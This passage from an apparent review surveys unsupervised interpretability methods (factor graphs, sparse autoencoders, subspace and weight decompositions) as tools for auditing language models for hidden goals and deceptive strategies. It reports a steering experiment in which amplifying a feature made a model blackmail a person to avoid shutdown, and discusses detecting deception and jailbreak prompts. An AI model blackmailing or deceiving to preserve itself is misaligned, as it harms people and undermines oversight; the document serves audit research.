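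The reconstruction works because each factor has some neurons connected to it alone. X1 is an in-anchor for Z1 because it feeds only Z1, and X4 is an out-anchor for Z1 because it responds only to Z1. Likewise, X3 is an in-anchor for Z2 and X5 is an out-anchor. The term comes from topic modelling, where an anchor is a word that belongs to only one topic. If every factor has at least one anchor of each type, the factorisation of A is unique except for the numbering of the factors. The reconstruction doesn't require knowing beforehand which neurons are the anchors.

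If we remove X3, two different pairs of factors can produce exactly the same arrows between neurons. X1 now influences X4, and X2 influences both X4 and X5. One factor could combine X1 and X2 to influence X4, while another carries X2's influence to X5. Alternatively, one factor could carry X1's influence to X4, while another carries X2's influence to both X4 and X5.

Recovering the table requires further assumptions: no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones, the statistical independences in the data match the graph, and each factor has at least two inputs. Under these conditions, the recordings determine the direction of every arrow, a result that Saulus and colleagues take from Lopez and colleagues.

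The values of the factors are harder to identify than the arrows. If we replaced Z1 with its cube and had X4's equation take the cube root first, no measurement of the neurons would reveal the change. In general, any one-to-one recoding of a factor can go undetected in this way. Saulus and colleagues prove that only changes of scale and starting point remain possible, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, if all factors are weighted sums of their inputs or all neurons are weighted sums of the factors that drive them. These results apply to models that share a factor graph in which every factor has an out-anchor.

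Saulus and colleagues think it reasonable to expect anchors in a large network, since some neurons may contribute to only one concept even if most contribute to many. They add that other frameworks usually make the stronger demand that every variable belong to a single factor. But even with anchors, the factorisation can miss variables. In the small network that rotated P and Q by 20 degrees before combining them, both hidden neurons depend on both inputs, so all four possible arrows are present and a single factor accounts for them. That factor has anchors and the factorisation is unique, yet the network represents two separate variables there.

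Language models probably have a lot of this overlap. Muratore and Mathis note that researchers expect a model's residual stream (the running activation that each layer reads and adds to) to carry more variables than it has dimensions. So there may be too few neurons to give each variable its own anchor. A deceptive strategy that shared all its neurons with ordinary computations could end up as part of another factor.

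### Fitting the model

For each pair of a neuron and a factor there are three possibilities: the neuron feeds the factor, the factor drives the neuron, or there is no connection. The method learns a probability for each, and it learns the equations at the same time. In each training step, it draws a graph from the current probabilities, computes the factors from the neurons that feed them, and uses the factors to predict the neurons. The score to maximise is

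S = E[ Σ log p(xⱼ | inputs of Xⱼ in the sampled graph) ],

where the sum covers every neuron that the experimenter did not force. A higher score means that the recorded values were more probable under the model's predictions.

The search has to satisfy three constraints, the first of which rules out loops. In a layered network, this only requires that every neuron feeding a factor lie in an earlier layer than every neuron the factor drives. For other systems, Saulus and colleagues use a general test for loops on the factor graph, which takes much less computation than checking the graph over neurons.

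The anchor constraint uses a score for each neuron i and factor k,

Qᵢₖ × Π (1 − Qᵢₗ),

where the product runs over all the other factors l. The score is 1 if the neuron feeds factor k and no other, and 0 if it feeds a second factor or doesn't feed k at all. During training, when the entries of Q can lie between 0 and 1, the scores for each factor must add up to at least 0.99. A matching rule covers out-anchors.

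The sparsity constraint limits the graph to a share of the possible connections, which the researchers set at 20%. For 96 neurons and three factors, this allows about 57 connections. Even if each connection went to a different neuron, the high-level model would leave out about 38 neurons. That is fine for a short description of the main computation, but the model could easily omit a rarely used strategy.

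Saulus and colleagues also prove a link between this objective and causal abstraction. If small changes in the learned equations' inputs cannot cause disproportionately large changes in their outputs, then the average gap between the two sides of the abstraction equation has an upper limit that falls linearly as S rises. Better predictions therefore give a stronger guarantee about the abstraction, but only on average over the interventions and inputs in the data.

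### Tests on simulated systems

The researchers first generated factor graphs with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, each of which had anchors. They gave the method the correct number of factors. They scored the results by pairing learned factors with true ones to maximize the absolute correlations, then averaging those correlations. Across 13 experiments in which at least one of the two sets of equations was linear, the score averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

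Partly wrong factors can also score well on this measure. For six of the experiments, Saulus and colleagues used random rotations to mix either the true factors or the learned ones, and the average correlations were still between 0.58 and 0.70. The average of 0.83 is clearly better, but the lowest result, 0.73, is only 0.05 above the 0.68 obtained by mixing the true factors, a difference well within the variation between graphs.

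When both sets of equations were nonlinear, the average correlation fell to about 0.63. A fall is expected in theory, because the factors could then be any recoding of the true ones. The randomized dependence coefficient, which also detects curved relationships, was 0.70 for 16 variables and 0.79 for 64. Other measures that should also tolerate recoding did not show the same recovery, and Saulus and colleagues say they need more graphs to explain the discrepancy.

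Intervening on the variables made little difference. In one linear setting, training only on recordings without interventions gave an average correlation of 0.83, against 0.81 with interventions included. This suggests that much of the accuracy in these simulations comes from the assumed factor structure, which may help less in a network that does not have it.

### Divisibility by 6

The only test on trained networks used five networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They learned to tell with almost perfect accuracy whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. The obvious strategy is to check divisibility by 2 from the last digit and by 3 from the sum of the digits.

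The researchers recorded all 96 neurons on 200,000 inputs. They also set each neuron in turn, on 500 inputs, to a value drawn from those it normally takes, and recorded the effects on later layers. The method learned three factors for each network from these recordings, without divisibility labels.

On the randomized dependence coefficient, the factors scored an average of 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for controls that the task does not require. With ordinary correlation, the averages were 0.41 and 0.03. The results for individual concepts, each with its best-matching factor, were much more uneven:

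| Concept | Ordinary correlation | Dependence coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The three highest dependence coefficients average only 0.58, which is hard to square with an overall 0.72.

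The result for divisibility by 2 is good evidence that the method can find a variable without labels. The result for divisibility by 6 is weaker than it looks. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that perfectly tracked only whether a number is even would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6, which is higher than the measured 0.37. The dependence coefficient of 0.55 is somewhat above 0.45, so the factors probably carry some information about divisibility by 3, but they do not isolate it. The sum of the digits did hardly better than the control for divisibility by 5.

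These scores may be low because the method missed a variable that the networks compute, or because the networks don't compute it in the expected way. For example, a network doesn't need to check divisibility by 3 when a number is odd, and Saulus and colleagues suggest that it might use a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. Training didn't use the labels, but the evaluation still compares the factors with concepts that people had guessed, so a factor that perfectly matched an unfamiliar strategy would score no better than a useless one.

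One could separate the two explanations by testing how well the high-level model predicts the effects of interventions not used in its training. Accurate predictions from factors that nobody recognised would suggest an unfamiliar strategy, and poor predictions failure. The reported scores for the arithmetic networks come from ordinary inputs only.

The theory also does not fully apply to this experiment. Every neuron in one hidden layer feeds every neuron in the next, so the literal wiring has a Boolean rank of 2, with one factor for everything that passes from the first hidden layer to the second and another for everything that passes from the second to the third. Those factors are unique but explain nothing, so to find anything more useful, the method has to ignore weak connections and accept a sparser graph that fits nearly as well. The uniqueness theorem does not cover such approximations.

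### The number of factors and the size of the network

The theory assumes that researchers know the right number of factors. If they asked for three in the five-neuron example, one factor could carry X1 to X4, another X3 to X5, and a third X2 to both. These factors would reproduce the table, but none has an out-anchor, so the anchor constraint would rule them out. The search would then have to distort the graph to use the third factor. Saulus and colleagues leave open what happens in practice when the number is wrong. For an auditor, asking for too few factors seems more dangerous than asking for too many, because the search could leave out a hidden goal in favor of ordinary variables that explain far more of the network's activity.

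The networks were also tiny. A single BERT activation has eight times as many entries as these networks have hidden neurons, and BERT computes one for every token at every layer. The time needed to check the constraints grows only in proportion to the number of neurons times the number of factors, so computing time may not be the main obstacle. But even these small experiments involved trying about 60 configurations for each system, and Saulus and colleagues report that both the quality of the results and the best settings varied considerably.

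In related work on genes, *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied factor graphs to a larger system, using data with 1,000 variables. The method builds graphs that cannot contain loops, so it needs no penalty for them, and it estimates a probability distribution over graphs instead of returning a single one. An auditor could use this distribution to see which arrows the data firmly support. Gu and colleagues did not test the method on neural networks.

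Saulus and colleagues did no steering tests either, but they name them as a priority for future work. In such a test, researchers would change a discovered factor inside a network and see whether the network's behaviour changes as the high-level model predicts. Without one, we can't tell whether a factor that tracks even numbers can control the answer or is just a useful summary of the activations.

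### Other ways to learn an abstraction

Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, also learn a high-level model without any information about its variables. Many different high-level models can be consistent with the same low-level system, including uninformative models whose variables never change. So they combine a penalty for causal inconsistency with a second penalty that favours the abstraction that best captures the variation in the low-level variables. The second penalty resembles principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most.

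According to Saulus and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues' approach requires linear causal models, linear translations between the levels, and interventions that shift variables instead of fixing them. Each low-level variable can also belong to only one high-level variable, so X2 in the five-neuron example could not contribute to both Z1 and Z2. The anchor assumption is much easier to satisfy than this restriction. The preference for variation is also a drawback when searching for hidden goals, because a strategy that is inactive on nearly all inputs causes very little variation.

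Other methods learn the translation between two levels when researchers already have information about both. In *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2024) learn it from a mixture of ordinary and interventional data. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) covers the case where both levels are linear.

*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) presents a method that needs neither interventional data nor matched samples. The method requires that translating high-level values to the low level and back returns the original values. But without interventional data, it cannot directly check that the two levels respond to interventions in the same way, and they are guaranteed to do so only if it finds the true abstraction.

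These methods suit a scientist who has both detailed and high-level measurements of the same system. An auditor could use them to find where a network represents a variable that someone has already measured, but would have no high-level measurements to supply for a goal that nobody has thought of.

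## Splitting activations and weights into parts

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because few concepts are present at once. For example, a sentence about the Byzantine Empire rarely mentions meningitis, so the network seldom has to distinguish the two in the same activation. Superposition may also make anchors scarce in a language model. Sparse autoencoders search for the overlapping directions without anchors, on the sole assumption that few directions are in use at any moment.

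### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common version. If x is an activation with D entries and z is the longer list, with M entries, then

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)),

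x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder. It computes M scores, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the M columns together form the dictionary. Each entry of z is a feature, and its value is how much of the matching direction the decoder adds.

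Training adjusts the weights and offsets (the b terms) to reduce the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² over millions of activations. Another version replaces TopK with a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, on the sum of the entries of z. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Without either restriction, a dictionary with more features than the activation has entries could rebuild the activation perfectly in infinitely many ways, such as by copying each neuron.

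A dictionary for two neurons could contain three directions, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder measures how far an activation extends along each direction and K is 1, the activation (2, 0) gets the scores 2, −1 and −1. The SAE keeps the 2 and rebuilds the activation exactly, so two neurons can represent three concepts. If the network instead adds two units of the first concept and one of the second, the activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Because the second concept's score is 0, the SAE would miss it even if K were 2. Larger activation spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces this interference but does not remove it.

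A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Its features therefore approximate steps in the layer's computation.

### Labelling a feature and testing it

Training produces thousands or millions of numbered, unnamed features. To label one, researchers usually collect texts on which it is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and ask a language model what the first group has in common. To test the label, they can have a language model mark new texts for the proposed concept and measure how well the marks agree with the feature's values. For example, one feature labeled "Byzantine Empire" responds to English, French and Spanish passages about the Eastern Roman Empire.

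A label of this kind describes when a feature is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers scale its value down or up during a run and see whether the output changes. The results can contradict the labels. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to stand for "green". The features responded to similar texts and favoured similar output words. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

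The researchers then looked at which later features each of the two influenced. The one that had shown no effect fed into features for hex codes, the six-character colour codes that programmers use, so they asked the model for the hex value of green while suppressing that feature. The answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The feature did have a causal role, which was missing from its standard description.

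To see how common the problem is, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the model's output. A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random order averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature, 0.381 with the later features added, and 0.355 with a list of favoured output words as well. Ten groups is a small sample, but this suggests that the texts most labels are based on are little better than chance for picking the causal feature from a group of similar ones.

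The same team found several features related to desperation and tested them in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant faces shutdown and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail, but amplifying the others did not, so an auditor who chose a feature by its label could easily have monitored one that did not have this effect.

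An SAE feature is at first only a candidate variable. Intervening on it can show that it is a cause of a particular output on a particular prompt, but amplifying it beyond its usual range shows the effects it can have more than the effects it normally has.

### Where expectations come back in

Researchers can train an SAE without naming any concepts in advance, but they still choose the training texts. A team at Google DeepMind had trained SAEs for a chat model on ordinary web-style text formatted as user messages, without any of the model's own replies. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later retrained or fine-tuned the SAEs on real conversations, the SAEs did better at a task that involved chat. For example, if a strategy appears only in long tasks that use software tools, and the training data contain no such tasks, nothing in training favors adding a feature for that strategy to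 the dictionary.

Labelling can also introduce human preconceptions. The model that writes the labels can only describe features in words, so a feature that matches no human concept will tend to be labelled with the nearest familiar one. A middling agreement score might be a sign of the mismatch, but it could also mean that the feature is noisy.

Researchers also have to choose which features to read. According to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Researchers typically start from a conversation that already looks worrying, or compare prompts that differ in the property they care about, so their choice of features again depends on a hypothesis about what to look for.

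One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train the SAE on the averages. The researchers tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Given a set of features and ten turns, it picked the right turn 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain exact phrases. Averaging produces a shorter list of features that is easier to read, but it would also dilute anything that happens in only a few words of a long reply.

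### Known and unknown concepts

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help with the practical problem of detecting requests with harmful intent. They expected SAEs to help because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data than one that can use every number in the activation, so it should work better on unfamiliar requests.

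The probes were trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

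*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent advantage for SAEs across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The tests included scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, conditions that might have favoured SAEs. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark built on 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting the concepts in text, and both prompting and fine-tuning beat them at making a model's answers include a given concept. Because of all these results and known faults in SAEs, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on them a lower priority.

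Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of the conclusion in *Steering LLMs?*. They found that SAEs can perform nearly as well on AxBench as LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute, if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Poor choice of features therefore explains some of the earlier failure. But the supervision doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

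Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from using SAEs for the wrong kind of task. In all of these tasks, the researcher names a concept and the method has to act on it. An SAE is at a disadvantage there because its reconstruction contains less information than the activation, which a probe can read directly. They think SAEs do well in tasks where the method has to find the concept.

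In one of their examples, Movva, an author of the position paper, led a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted how many readers responded, and labelled only those. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or using topic models did, and human evaluators found the hypotheses more helpful. A similar analysis of the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots showed that those raters often favoured toxic responses and marked down ones that stressed environmental sustainability.

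Their other main example comes from a language model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line, which ended in "rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise and find its rhyme at the end of the second line. But a feature for "rabbit" and another for words that rhyme with "it" were already active when the first line ended. Intervention experiments confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. It mattered that the "rabbit" feature was so specific, because a feature that responded to all animals would not have shown whether the model was planning the rhyme.

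The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Nanda, who heads the DeepMind team, concludes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations but lose to simple methods when the concept is known. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a public exchange that the harmful-intent experiment does not test how well SAEs decompose activations, since even a perfect decomposition might not yield probes that generalise better. Smith and colleagues themselves mention that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the linear probe had assembled it from many others. For an auditor, a method that returns the model's own concepts could be more useful than one that returns the researcher's, even if it scores lower.

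Still, the evidence that SAEs help discover unanticipated concepts is thinner than the evidence that they don't help detect known ones. The negative studies compared SAEs with strong alternatives on hundreds of concepts, while the positive studies mostly report individual finds. When Smith and colleagues used SAEs to debug their data, they quickly discovered formatting differences they hadn't anticipated between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended with brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could pick out such accidental patterns about as well.

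Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a modest sense, for a concept that the researcher could not have specified in advance as the answer. The concept itself may be familiar, as rabbits, rhymes and toxicity are. These cases show that SAEs can lead researchers to a test that nobody had thought of, which is what the Othello researchers lacked before "mine" and "yours". They are not evidence that SAEs can help people understand a variable for which they have no concept.

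Marks doubts that unanticipated problems are the main reason to study a model's internals, and attributes about 35% of the value to them. Marks thinks more of the value lies in cases where people know the distinction they want but cannot collect data that separates its two sides. For example, a model might tell users what it believes or what they believe, and the answers would look the same whenever the user is right.

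### Subspaces instead of single directions

An SAE gives each value of a variable its own feature. If a network keeps track of the previous word, an SAE may have one feature for "the" and another for "under", with nothing to show that both are values of the same variable. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) looks for a subspace of several dimensions that represents the whole variable.

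Methods that split activation space into subspaces rely on the fact that a variable takes one value at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". The representations of these values can safely overlap, because the network never has to represent two of them at once. But the previous word and the topic of the text can occur in any combination, so the network does better to keep their representations perpendicular. If it does, activation space will divide into perpendicular subspaces with one variable in each.

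Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the activations, cuts the rotated list into blocks, and measures how close each activation is to its nearest neighbour within each block. It adjusts the rotation to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, nearest neighbour of hₙ⁽ˢ⁾),

where hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the nth rotated activation that lies in block s, and N is the number of activations. Rotation preserves the distances between whole activations, so the method cannot cheat by shrinking everything.

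The small network that rotates its inputs P and Q by 20 degrees shows why this might work. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 slightly noisy activations, 250 for each combination of P and Q. Along the axes that match P and Q, each coordinate forms two clusters of 500 points. Along the network's own neurons, each coordinate forms four clusters of 250, which for the first neuron lie near −0.34, 0, 0.60 and 0.94. Each point's nearest neighbour is about twice as far away when a cluster of the same width has half as many points. Minimising this distance therefore favours the axes that separate P from Q, whereas the factor method would have merged the two variables.

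The method also has to find the block sizes. It starts with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much one block reveals about the other. If the estimate is above a threshold, the method merges the two blocks and continues.

In a toy network that represented 40 features in 12 dimensions, with two groups of 20 and at most one active feature in each group, the method separated the groups almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn then tested it on GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had worked out by hand how the model completes certain sentences. They ran interchange interventions on one subspace at a time to see whether the effect of a known variable, such as the previous word, was concentrated in one subspace. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and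 approaches 1 if only one has any effect.

The method scored an average of 0.71 across five tests and three ways of scaling the effects, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE features and 0.21 for random subspaces. Huang and Hahn regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. Without scaling, the clustered SAE features did better than the method on two of the five tests. The researchers also used the test results to choose the method's settings, which an auditor couldn't do without known variables to test against.

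Encouragingly, the method also found separate subspaces in one layer for the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the general topic, without being given these categories. Each subspace kept its meaning across inputs.

The most interesting test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, where there was no known answer to check the result against. The prompt stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asked the model to complete the same claim. The model repeated "Literature" about 60% of the time and otherwise gave the true answer, physics. Huang and Hahn ran the prompt again with an invented name, about which the model had no stored facts, and copied a single 256-dimensional subspace from that run into the original one. The model then always answered "Literature", as it did when they copied the entire 1,536-dimensional activation. Copying the same subspace from a run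 that disrupted only the false statement had almost no effect. A different subspace, of 64 dimensions, mattered only for the false statement. The method had therefore separated facts stored in the model from information in the prompt.

There is some reason to think those two subspaces are causal variables, although the researchers warn they don't know the full computation around them. The rest are candidates, because the objective measures only how activations are distributed, not how the network uses them. Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation. The search also began with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the model believes it is being tested, would probably share its subspace with something else.

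### Splitting the weights

Activations show what a network represents on the inputs that researchers run. The weights determine everything it can compute, including computations that those inputs don't trigger. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

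W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Subcomponent c measures how far the incoming activation extends along the direction V_c and writes a proportional amount along the direction U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

For each input, a small network predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent, between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g is 1, it stays as it is. If g is 0, the method may remove it entirely, weaken it or leave it alone, and the output should be the same in every case. Training combines four losses:

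- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
- The stochastic reconstruction loss measures how far the output moves when random numbers scale all the subcomponents at once.
- A layerwise version scales the subcomponents of one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
- The importance loss adds up |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive constant, and so pushes the method to treat as many as possible as removable.

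The random scaling helps detect important parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one part raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together could miss both. Random scaling usually weakens one more than the other, which changes the score.

The method worked almost perfectly on toy networks. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, it had 20 subcomponents available but used only five, one for each feature, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The directions it found had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true ones, where 1 means identical. The similarity was also 1.000 for a network with 40 features in ten dimensions.

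Another toy network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method split its input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. It split the output weights into 50 parts that were nearly always active together, which suggests a single mechanism. The researchers had not known which answer to expect. An earlier method had found 100 separate output mechanisms, but they now think this was an error caused by a badly chosen setting for how many parts could be active. The new method is also sensitive to a setting. When the importance loss had too much weight, it too split the output mechanism into about 100 pieces. In a toy network, researchers can often tell from the answer which setting is right.

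In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The new version has five losses. In addition to random scaling, it searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains against it. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, so that unrelated mechanisms do not end up in the same part. It drops the layerwise loss and uses an explicit remainder to make the parts add up exactly to the original weights.

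The researchers split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use. On average, the model needed about 205 of them for each token. Many had clear roles. One helped to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts words for emotions.

The reconstruction was less impressive. Prediction loss rose from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 with random scaling, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important subcomponents, a level that the original had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. Removing certain combinations of subcomponents classified as unimportant can also badly distort the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for the worst removals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After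 160 steps, it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness might not be desirable, but a gap this large means that the "unimportant" label holds only for typical removals.

The parts and the remainder must add up to the original weights, so the method can't discard a dormant mechanism. This makes it attractive for finding hidden goals, but the method doesn't guarantee that such a mechanism will get its own part. The importance scores come from ordinary inputs, so a mechanism that does nothing on any of them could stay in the remainder or be spread across parts that appear unused.

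The approach has also worked less well on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the adversarial version to one weight matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A judge model saw four texts on which a part was active and one that belonged to a different part, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2, but only 20% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with 20% for random guessing.

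Cao and colleagues argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that one cannot tell from the weights alone which one the model uses. Their method ties each part to a feature learned from activations, much as in an SAE, and trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they make up instead of that of the whole model. With this method, the judge succeeded 68%, 62% and 57% of the time. When the researchers removed parts of the Qwen matrix that seemed to affect a chosen feature, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts. For the adversarial version, the ratio was 0.9, no better than random.

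They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts, and recovered much of a known mechanism that the model uses to predict which name comes next. This is the largest complete decomposition so far, but some parts were too broad. For example, one part covered a token after any name, whereas the known mechanism distinguishes between names.

At the larger scale, Cao and colleagues dropped the losses that require unimportant parts to be removable in any combination, because those losses gave mixed or worse results. That requirement was the best reason to regard the parts as causal mechanisms. Parameter decomposition comes closer than SAEs to building causation into its objective, but in language models its parts are still only candidate mechanisms until someone removes them and checks the effect.

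### Grouping a model's possible answers

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) describes distribution-level feature discovery, a method that starts with the whole range of answers a model might give to a prompt. Researchers who study how a model produces an answer usually pick the answer first.

They sample 500 continuations and describe each in two ways. One description is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The other records how strongly each transcoder feature in the prompt pushed the model towards that continuation. To estimate this, they multiply the feature's activation by the rate at which a small change in it would alter the score of each token, and average over the tokens. The method then sorts the continuations into clusters by minimising

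H + β[γ D_meaning + (1 − γ) D_mechanism].

H measures how many bits it takes to record which cluster each continuation belongs to, so it favours few clusters. The two D terms measure how much the members of a cluster differ in meaning and in mechanism. A higher β gives finer clusters, and γ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism.

When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B who sang a song about God being one of us, it made up many different artists. The coarsest clusters of answers reflected style: a solo singer with the title in bold, a band with extra details, and an answer with little formatting. The names varied widely within each cluster, although a person would probably have sorted the answers by artist.

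On 300 ambiguous questions, the method had the lowest combined error in 94% of comparisons with standard clustering. This is not very informative, because the score included both descriptions and the standard methods used only one. Steering was a better test. The researchers took a typical continuation from each cluster, found the five or ten features with the strongest influence for or against it, and strengthened or weakened that influence. The correlation between the strength of the change and the model's preference for that cluster was 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings. It was 0.10 to 0.22 when the features came from a random member of the cluster, and about zero for clusters based on meaning alone.

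These correlations are modest, but they suggest that the features attached to the clusters have some causal influence. The clusters are groups of outputs, not variables inside the model. The features attached to them are candidate causes, and Cho and colleagues point out that a successful intervention does not rule out that other features would have worked too.

The most promising aspect for finding deception is that answers with the same meaning can fall into different clusters. A model that says "I don't know" because it lacks the answer might use different features from one that says it to hide the answer. But the method can only sort answers in the sample. If a model gave a deceptive answer once in 10,000 tries, a sample of 500 would contain no deceptive answers about 95% of the time.

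## When the recovered variables are unique

An unsupervised method always returns some set of variables. If a different set fits the same data equally well, an auditor has no reason to trust either one, and a hidden goal that shows up in one set may be missing from the other. Variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, apart from harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling. The anchor theorems for factor graphs gave one sufficient set of assumptions, but weaker assumptions often seem sufficient when they are not.

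### Why independence is not enough

Suppose a network computes two independent quantities, s₁ and s₂, and mixes them into the activations of two neurons. Each quantity is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher sees only the neurons and looks for two independent quantities that could have produced them. The true pair is one solution. Another is the true pair rotated by 45 degrees:

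t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

The covariance of t₁ and t₂ is half the difference between the variances of s₂ and s₁. This difference is zero, so t₁ and t₂ are independent, because Gaussian quantities mixed in this way are independent whenever their covariance is zero. Any other angle works too, because the probability of a point (s₁, s₂) depends only on its distance from the centre. More data would not help distinguish the rotated pairs, since they all predict the same data.

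If the two quantities are spread evenly over a range instead, the points fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When t₁ is at its largest, t₂ must be 0, so the rotated pair is no longer independent and the researcher can reject it. In general, independent sources in a linear mixture are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this solution stops working once the mixing can be nonlinear. For example, we can turn people's heights and weights into two independent variables by keeping height and replacing weight with a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is evenly spread at every height, so it is independent of height. We could instead keep weight and replace height with a height percentile among people of the same weight, which gives a different independent pair. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues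 proved a related result about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a separate variable for each factor behind a dataset, such as the shape and colour of an object. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets fit the data equally well, with every new variable depending on every old one.

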